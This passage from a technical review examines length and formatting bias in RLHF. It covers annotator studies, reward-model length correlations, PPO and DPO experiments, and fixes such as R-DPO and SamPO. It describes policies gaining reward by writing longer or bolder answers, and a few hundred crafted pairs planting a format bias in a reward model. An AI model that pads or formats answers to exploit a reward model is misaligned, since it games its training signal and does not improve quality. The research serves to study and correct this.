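Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Both correlations are much higher than HelpSteer's 0.24 for complexity, but hidden instructions had been used to make these answers more varied. Assertiveness and complexity were also hard to separate, because annotators tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive.

Another problem with the figure for assertiveness is that annotators were answering the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" A good explanation is usually persuasive, so annotators would give good answers higher scores even if they were unaffected by a confident tone.

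The hidden instructions give better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers chose them. Answers written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality scores, and asking for more assertiveness or complexity raised the scores slightly. But the cautious answers may have scored low partly because of refusals rather than tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal was the error that lowered quality the most in the first experiment.

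Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but they call this preliminary evidence. The two models differ in size, training data and developer, and Cohere had also used preference scores to fine-tune Command. Isolating the effect of preference training would require comparing the same model with and without it. The researchers' comparison does show that a model can score well without sounding especially assertive.

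### Whether people prefer longer answers

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length up to a point and then fell as repetition became a problem. Earlier research also found that people rated longer summaries higher, as *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) notes. (The four LLM judges in that paper chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided.)

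Other preference data show almost no difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses data in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and found that preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. Answers with higher individual ratings weren't longer either. Those rated 3 out of 7 averaged 49.7 words, and those rated 7 averaged 48.3.

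This is a counterexample to the idea that annotators always favour length, but it covers a narrow range of lengths. Bansal and colleagues limited the answers to 128 tokens, so annotators never compared a paragraph with a full page. Equal averages could also hide opposite preferences, with people choosing longer answers to some prompts and shorter ones to others. The researchers warn that their result does not mean people never prefer longer answers.

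Testing whether length itself matters requires changing it while keeping the content the same. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) approximates this with speech. Listeners heard pairs of clips with the same meaning, one in concise wording and the other in richer wording. They preferred the richer clip 54.7% of the time, which is close to chance, while automatic judges chose it about 70% of the time. These results may not apply to written answers, and the richer clips differed in more than duration.

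The largest effect comes from an experiment with practising lawyers. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions for each level asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers could equally have been favouring length.

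Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now longer than the excellent answer by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so a majority now preferred the answer from the lower-quality instructions.

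If length helps the longer answer equally in both versions and nothing else changes, it accounts for about 13 of the original 20 percentage points above an even split. Putting the same two win rates into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward of about 0.56 for being the longer answer and 0.30 for being the excellent one. The previous section's main example showed the opposite pattern, with correctness earning twice as much reward as length.

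These estimates are uncertain because only 12 lawyers took part. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in the win rate runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. More importantly, the new answers differed in more than length. A model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 will probably cover more issues, and a lawyer may have good reason to want them covered. Yang and colleagues say their calculation does not separate length bias from real differences in substance.

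The size of the length difference seemed to matter less than which answer was longer. In the original comparisons, the higher-quality answer won 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length, 65.7% of those with the largest, and slightly more of those in between. A reward model can't represent a fixed preference for the longer answer, because the gaps between its scores add up. If an 800-word answer beats a 600-word one by 0.5, and a 1,000-word answer beats the 800-word one by the same amount, then the 1,000-word answer must beat the 600-word one by 1. Small preferences between answers of similar length can therefore give a very long answer a large reward advantage.

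### Choosing and rating can give different results

Lawyers in the same study also scored answers against detailed lists of criteria written by legal experts. The higher-quality answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. That answer was nearly always the longer one, so the criteria may have made the lawyers less sensitive to length. The criteria may also have made the lawyers less sensitive to quality, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

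Bansal and colleagues had one group of annotators rate answers individually and another compare them in pairs. The preferences implied by the ratings matched the direct comparisons for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. In most mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, but the two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. In one case, the annotators who compared the answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while those who rated answers individually marked the same answer down for its density.

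Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since the two groups were different people. But it makes HelpSteer2's low correlation for verbosity a poor guide to how annotators choose when they compare answers directly. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately, although they saw the two answers to a prompt together.

### Inferring motives from choices

A label doesn't record why an annotator chose the longer answer, as with the two answers about the number 91. A correlation between length and preference can show that a reward model would predict the labels better by taking length into account, but it can't explain the annotators' choices either. Controlled experiments help, but none can change length alone, because adding new information also makes an answer more complete, and adding words without information makes it repetitive.

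An annotator's overall impression of an answer can also influence all its attribute ratings, which makes correlations between them harder to interpret. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing annotators an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in them, which should not depend on the prompt. It seems that once people had decided an answer was bad, they found more things wrong with it. Checking for errors can also influence the overall quality score. Error reports and quality scores were more closely related when the same annotators gave both than when separate groups did. Both effects could raise the HelpSteer correlations, because its annotators scored all five attributes of an answer together.

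Annotators for HelpSteer3 wrote a sentence or two explaining each preference, and Wang and colleagues searched these explanations for keywords. Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of them, words related to coherence in 49.5%, and words related to verbosity, such as "concise", "detailed" or "longer", in 31.2%. The share for verbosity is high, given that the guidelines said it should rarely affect the ranking directly. But it combines praise for brevity with praise for detail, so it doesn't show which annotators preferred. Annotators may also not know, or not say, what influenced them.

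People's choices are also quite noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored information about them, ten participants repeated some of their own comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people with fixed preferences would be this consistent if they chose the answer they liked less one time in five. The paper uses only the strong preferences to test its models, because the slight ones were too inconsistent.

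Newer evidence comes from recording how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated where people were looking as they compared two answers. When one annotator compared answers about flavourings for beef patties, their gaze lingered on the chosen answer's strange remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon. Such records could show whether people read a long answer to the end before preferring it, but not whether a long look at a sentence means that the reader liked it or was trying to work out what it meant.

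## Experiments with a learned reward model and reinforcement learning

Annotators' preferences reach the policy through a reward model, which may exaggerate some and miss others. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preferences, ran PPO against each, and measured how much of the improvement came from longer answers. Later work on length bias builds on these experiments.

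All three datasets are about helpfulness, but their labels come from different sources. For WebGPT, people compared 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the winner. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies written by a language model. The model was instructed to make one reply in each pair unhelpful, and that reply counts as the loser without anyone judging the pair.

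The reward models and policies all started from versions of Llama-7B, an open model that Meta released in early 2023. With β at 0.04, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, the model also mentioned discomfort, the risk of injury, personal choice, medical conditions and medication, then concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Another question asks which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other three options at length. The PPO model padded its first answer and ended up with a worse explanation, but its second answer was better as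 well as much longer.

### Reward gained at equal length

Longer answers had higher rewards in all three settings, so PPO could raise the average reward just by making answers longer. To measure how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range.

Suppose half of a model's answers are short, with a reward of 0, and half are long, with a reward of 1. After training, 90% are long, and both kinds score 0.1 higher. The average reward has risen by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1.0. Of that rise, 0.1 (20%) comes from higher rewards at the same length, and 0.4 (80%) comes from writing long answers more often.

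The table gives the results for ordinary PPO. The last column is the share for a second run with β at 0.12.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length | Share with β at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less precise than it looks because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few fell into the same groups as the SFT model's answers, leaving little to compare. The run with the higher β kept lengths closer together, so its figure of 15% is probably more reliable, though it still means that most of the gain came from length. The researchers point out that Stack's share may be high because the SFT model's answers were already close to the maximum length, which left PPO little room to add more.

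This method attributes to length the effect of anything that changes with it. If a 200-token answer scores higher than a 100-token one because it covers a second cause of the problem, the difference still counts as a gain from length. The results show that PPO raised the reward mainly by moving to longer answers, but not whether the added text was useful.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

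$$r(x,y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length of } y}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest, at 1, when the answer has the target length $L$, and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. As a further check, the researchers skipped training, sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, compared the results with the SFT model's answers on 500 prompts per dataset. Each cell gives the win rate against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

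| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in every setting. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

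Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour longer answers, but that preference cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, it should have made the longest of eight SFT answers win more often than the answers from length-only PPO, which were shorter. The longest SFT answers did no better than ordinary ones, so PPO must have changed something besides length, even though its reward measured only length.

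The researchers suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat or ramble, but the SFT model rarely writes such text, so the penalty for it is high. Adding more description lengthens an answer with a smaller penalty. On RLCD, the run without a penalty fits this explanation, as its answers grew to 163 tokens and won only 51% of the time.

The results differed on Stack, where picking the longest SFT answer won 57% of comparisons, almost as many as PPO with the learned reward. More than half of the reward gain on Stack came from higher scores at equal length, but those higher scores earned few extra wins from the judges.

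A policy that beats its SFT model 58% of the time may therefore have learned nothing about good content from its reward model. The experiment doesn't prove that the learned rewards measured only length, because two policies can win equally often for different reasons, and the win rate doesn't show which reason applies.

### The effect of a stronger KL penalty

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, so it should also keep answers closer to their original length. Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12, the highest value at which training still worked. In this table, a win rate below 50% means the method did worse than ordinary PPO.

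| Dataset | SFT length | Length with β at 0.04 | Length with β at 0.12 | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 45% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 43% |

The stronger penalty removed most of the increase in length on WebGPT but none of it on RLCD. On RLCD, the average reward still fell from 5.50 to 5.20 and the answers lost more often to those of ordinary PPO, so the penalty must have limited some other change.

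On WebGPT, the SFT model seldom wrote answers as long as PPO's, so producing them meant a large KL divergence from the SFT model. On RLCD, the lengths of PPO's answers were closer to the SFT model's, which may be why a higher β did not change them.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, found a similar trade-off. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a chatbot based on Llama, with many combinations of PPO settings. Their reward model was trained on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. A larger β prevented excessive growth in length but kept the policy close to the starting model and lowered its score when GPT-4 compared the policy with that model. β made little difference when the researchers also capped the rewards. Smaller PPO updates raised the score by around 2.5 points at a given length, but the best update size was harder to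 find once rewards were capped. The researchers found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

Some of the extra length on WebGPT seems to have been unnecessary. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation, answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers, which averaged 230. Excluding long answers from the updates gave an average of 127 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The longer answers therefore had no measurable advantage, even with judges that may favour length. Rescaling worked less well on Stack and RLCD, with win rates of 46% and 41%.

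None of these changes to PPO brought answers back to the SFT model's length. On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the remaining reward gain still came from longer answers.

### Tracing the cause to the reward model

PPO itself can favour longer answers under some conditions. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a small reasoning model and found that its loss fell as its answers got longer. The standard loss is an average over the tokens in an answer, so the penalty for a wrong final result is smaller per token in a longer answer. A model that often fails can therefore reduce its loss by writing more.

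A control experiment suggests that PPO itself was not the main cause of the longer answers in Singhal and colleagues' runs. They trained another reward model on judgments of which answer was less harmful, where a short refusal is often the safest choice. Its rewards correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. Since the algorithm was the same, the increases in the other runs probably came from their rewards.

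The next table compares the preference data with the reward models trained on them. The second column shows the share of pairs in which the longer answer won. The correlations are between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt, since this within-prompt correlation is the kind that affects the policy.

| Dataset | Longer answer won | Reward model accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
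|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The reward models' scores depend heavily on length, even though the labels favour longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, the labels favoured the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72, which means length accounts for about half of the variation in reward. The reward model was also only about 6 percentage points more accurate than always choosing the longer answer.

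Other groups found the same problem in different data. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers and used it to score 4,000 answers from an SFT model. Longer answers tended to get higher scores. Chen and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of answers from OpenAssistant. It agreed with the annotators on 86.8% of pairs when they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 39.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, when they had chosen the shorter one.

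### Balanced data and easy examples

For the balanced-data columns in the table, Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the length imbalance. They discarded pairs until, for every size of difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. For example, they kept as many pairs with a winner 20 tokens longer as pairs with a winner 20 tokens shorter. Length alone could then no longer predict the winner.

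This worked well on Stack. The correlation with length disappeared, and the reward model still chose the right answer 61.9% of the time. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for ordinary PPO, and these shorter answers won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's. This is the best evidence that the reward model caused the increase in length on Stack, because only its training data had changed. The win rate is also hard to explain by a judge bias towards length, which would have favoured ordinary PPO's longer answers.

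On WebGPT, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. The reward model had learned almost nothing when it couldn't rely on length, though balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from, which may explain part of the drop. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so unequal numbers of longer and shorter preferred answers can't be its only cause.

The researchers trained each reward model for five passes through its data and, for every pair, recorded the winner's score minus the loser's. They averaged this gap over all passes except the first, which was noisy. A large positive average means the model scored the labelled winner much higher than the loser, and a large negative one means it did the reverse.

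Most averages were close to zero, so the models never learned to predict most of the labels with any confidence. When they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, whether they were right or wrong. They did this even on some training pairs where the shorter answer was labelled the winner, although they had seen those pairs several times.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a few easy pairs have an outsized effect. If a model can't find a pattern in most of the labels, the pairs it can predict will shape its scores, and length is an easy feature to learn. This fits the results, but it is an interpretation of which examples were easy for the models, and the researchers did not test it directly. When they tried removing the easiest RLCD pairs, the resulting reward model was less confident about the rest, as on WebGPT. Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 13 billion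 parameters improved its accuracy only slightly.

### A format bias from a few hundred pairs

A reward model can learn features other than length from a small part of its data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this with bold text and lists in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every pair containing these formats from a dataset of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, then added a small number of new pairs in which the answers differed only in that the winner used the format and the loser did not.

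They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. A model unaffected by formatting should choose the formatted answer half the time.

| Share of added pairs | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.70% is only a few hundred pairs. These are enough because the two answers in each new pair differ only in format, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the format. The rest of the data contains neither format, so no other pairs counteract this preference. Each pair of ordinary preference data would have a weaker effect, because a well-formatted answer usually differs from the other answer in more than format and sometimes loses. The experiment shows that a few hundred pairs can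 create a format bias, but not how much of the bias in existing models arose this way.

Format biases are common in existing reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, chose the bold version 98% of the time but was neutral on lists, at 50.5%. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, chose bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%. A reward model can therefore strongly favour one format but not another, and a test for length bias alone would not detect this.

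The biases also carried over to policies. When the researchers ran PPO with a reward model trained to favour both formats, the policy used more bold text and lists than the SFT model did. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh answers both increased these formats more than one round of DPO did. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to both methods repeatedly sampling new answers and raising the probability of high-scoring ones. Weaker constraints could also account for some of the difference, because PPO started with a β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO, and the repeated rounds of DPO replaced the reference policy each time.

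### Which findings hold for newer reward models

Reward models built on newer base models still have a length bias if developers train them in the usual way. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on Anthropic's comparisons. The Gemma model agreed with the annotators on 80.9% of the pairs where the annotators chose the longer answer and 47.6% of those where they chose the shorter one. For the Qwen model, the figures were 80.7% and 56.9%. These gaps are smaller than the one in Chen and colleagues' older model, though the datasets differ.

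Zhao and colleagues also found that the relation between length and reward is curved. They trained a small network to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. An answer that grows from 50 to 100 tokens would therefore gain much more reward than one that grows from 200 to 250. A single correlation does not show this curve, and a correction that subtracts a fixed amount per token would be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

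The plateau also keeps small preferences for longer answers from adding up to a huge reward for a very long one. But its position probably depends on the training data, since Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy produced answers well over 100 tokens long. The fitted curve also combines answers to different prompts, so some of its shape may reflect which kinds of question get short or long answers.

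Some recent reward models have the opposite bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length (averaging 171 and 184 words), then rewrote the correct one to be much wordier (averaging 477 words). The figures below show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

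| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model, from the OpenAssistant project, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length. It chose the wordy correct solution 83.7% of the time, presumably because it was longer. Singhal and colleagues described this bias, which would look like good mathematical judgment in a test where the correct answers happened to be long.

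The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but their accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when those solutions were rewritten to be wordy. Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected when they chose training data to prevent a preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or made the reasoning harder to follow. It is reasonable to score a padded solution lower, but ranking a wrong solution above a padded correct one is still an error.

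School mathematics is also a narrow test. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five models. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 by a similar measure, though on different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues combined the answers to all prompts on AlpacaEval and found a higher average correlation, 0.316, for five reward models. Much of that correlation must come from differences between prompts, which do not affect the policy.

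We can therefore no longer assume, from Singhal and colleagues' results, that reward models score longer answers higher. This is still true of models trained on ordinary comparisons without any correction, but a carefully trained model may have little length bias on general prompts and may penalise length on mathematics. Singhal and colleagues also found that reward models can turn a slight pattern in the data into a strong bias, and the experiments with bold text and lists confirm this.

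They measured how much reward comes from length only for Llama-7B and the three datasets, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages from a modern reward model. Fein and colleagues tested scoring and best-of-N selection but did not train policies, so their results can't show how PPO with the newer reward models would affect answer length.

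## Experiments with direct preference optimisation

The length bias in the PPO experiments also appears in many DPO-trained models, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Their answers become longer, sometimes much longer than those in their training data. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase comes from the preference data and how much from the loss function.

### A reward summed over tokens

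For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The two terms inside the sigmoid are the implicit rewards of the two answers, so the loss falls as the preferred answer's reward pulls ahead. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

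$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Each term in the sum is a token's log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.

Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and the average log-ratio per token is 0.01 in both. The log-ratios sum to 2 and 1, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one, and the longer answer gets the higher reward. If the average log-ratio is −0.01, the rewards are −0.2 and −0.1, and the shorter answer gets the higher reward. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them would give both answers the same score in either case.

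Summing therefore increases the magnitude of a longer answer's reward, but the reward can be negative, so it is not always higher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, decided against using the implicit reward to rank mathematical solutions because its absolute value grows with length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a simpler account, in which DPO encourages verbosity whenever preferred answers are systematically longer. This account leaves out negative rewards, which can easily arise in training. Afanasyev and Iov (2026) point out in *SLIME* that a policy can reduce its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, provided that the rejected answer loses even more probability. In the example, a preferred answer with an average log-ratio of −0.01 has the higher reward only if the rejected answer's average is below −0.02.

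Summing the log-ratios is also mathematically correct. An average log-ratio of 0.01 per token makes a 200-token answer 7.4 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and a 100-token answer 2.7 times as likely. The summed reward is larger for the long answer because the policy has moved further towards it. With unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model, and with perfect training, the gaps between implicit rewards would match the gaps between the true rewards at any length. Any length bias that summing causes must therefore come from limited data, data that don't fit the model, or imperfect training.

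### Answers twice as long as the data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues were the first to study length in DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies and on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They sampled 256 answers from each trained model.

In the dialogue data, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. Preferred summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, a difference of 8%. The DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many were well outside the usual range of lengths in the data. Answers were longer when β was smaller.

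To find the cause, Park and colleagues used the implicit reward as a reward model and measured how it varied with answer length. On the answers in the dataset, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers generated by the policies, including policies trained with a length penalty, length explained 30–46% of the variance in the reward (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). The researchers conclude that DPO has the same kind of problem as PPO. The implicit reward has little or no length bias on answers like those it was trained on, but it favours longer answers when they are unlike the training data, and no preference labels correct this.

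The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the implicit reward would tend to rise with length on a policy's own answers anyway. When a policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers from the policy therefore tend to have a larger sum, as in the example with an average of 0.01. Answers written by other models or people can have an average above or below zero, so they may not show this pattern. The implicit reward is also calculated from the policy, so it measures how the policy has changed but can't be independent evidence of why.

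The doubling in length is a solid result, whatever its cause. It could still originate in the labels, because a small reward for length can have a large effect when β is low.

### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a fixed amount α for every token, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

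The optimal policy is the reweighted reference policy from earlier, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the loss for length-regularised DPO, or R-DPO:

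$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)\right].$$

The new term discourages length, even though it has a plus sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the annotator's choice, so the policy learns less from the pair. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01 and a length difference of 100 tokens, R-DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.27 if the longer answer was preferred and 0.73 if the shorter one was.

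Even a small α can have a large effect. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the exact solution makes an answer about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the reference policy, than an equally good one that is 100 tokens shorter. The extra 100 tokens would have to add one unit of reward to cancel the penalty. The penalty per token is the same for an essay as for a yes-or-no question, so using this method means assuming that one value of α suits the whole dataset.

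Park and colleagues found that R-DPO kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length than DPO did. They had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The length penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so the similar win rates of much shorter answers suggest that the extra text added little.

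The length penalty also let the researchers test whether length is just a measure of distance from the reference policy, since raising β reduces both. Some policies trained with a low β and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those of a policy trained with a β of 0.5 and no penalty. Yet they had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. A policy can therefore change a lot in ways that raise its win rate without writing longer answers. The experiment doesn't identify those changes.

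Park and colleagues also suggest why DPO often reaches its best win rate within a few hundred training steps and then stops improving. They compared two runs on the dialogue data, both with β at 0.1. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers in the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data) and reached its highest win rate there. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-regularised run improved steadily for two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate, answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

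In their view, ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 rates more highly, and then fails to learn subtler qualities. This is plausible, and the win rate did stop rising while answers kept getting longer. But the regularised policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy, so it may have avoided some other kind of over-optimisation. A comparison of two runs can't separate these explanations.

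### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a long preferred answer, because there are more token log-ratios to sum, and underestimates the reward of a short one. In their account, long preferred answers then contribute more to training, and the policy becomes verbose.

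Part of this argument is doubtful. DPO gives less weight to a pair once the preferred answer has the higher reward, so overestimating that reward should reduce the pair's weight. In the example with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.475. But a 200-token preferred answer contributes twice as many terms to the update as a 100-token rejected one. It is hard to tell which effect matters more without an experiment.

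Their method, SamPO, sums the same number of terms for each answer. It counts the tokens in the shorter answer, picks that many at random from each answer and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the example, it would use all 100 tokens of the rejected answer and a random 100 of the preferred answer's 200. Both sums would be about 1, so neither answer would have an advantage.

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The preferred answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu 2, an open SFT model with 13 billion parameters, on each subset and on the full dataset. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness. Before this training, the model scored 49.7.

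| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the preferred answers were always shorter, DPO sharply lowered the model's average benchmark score, while SamPO left it unchanged. Both methods used the same pairs, so the loss function must be responsible for the difference. When the preferred answers were longer, which is supposed to make DPO verbose, the two methods scored about the same. The experiment shows that summing over tokens can harm a model, but it measured benchmark scores, so it provides little evidence about why answers get longer.

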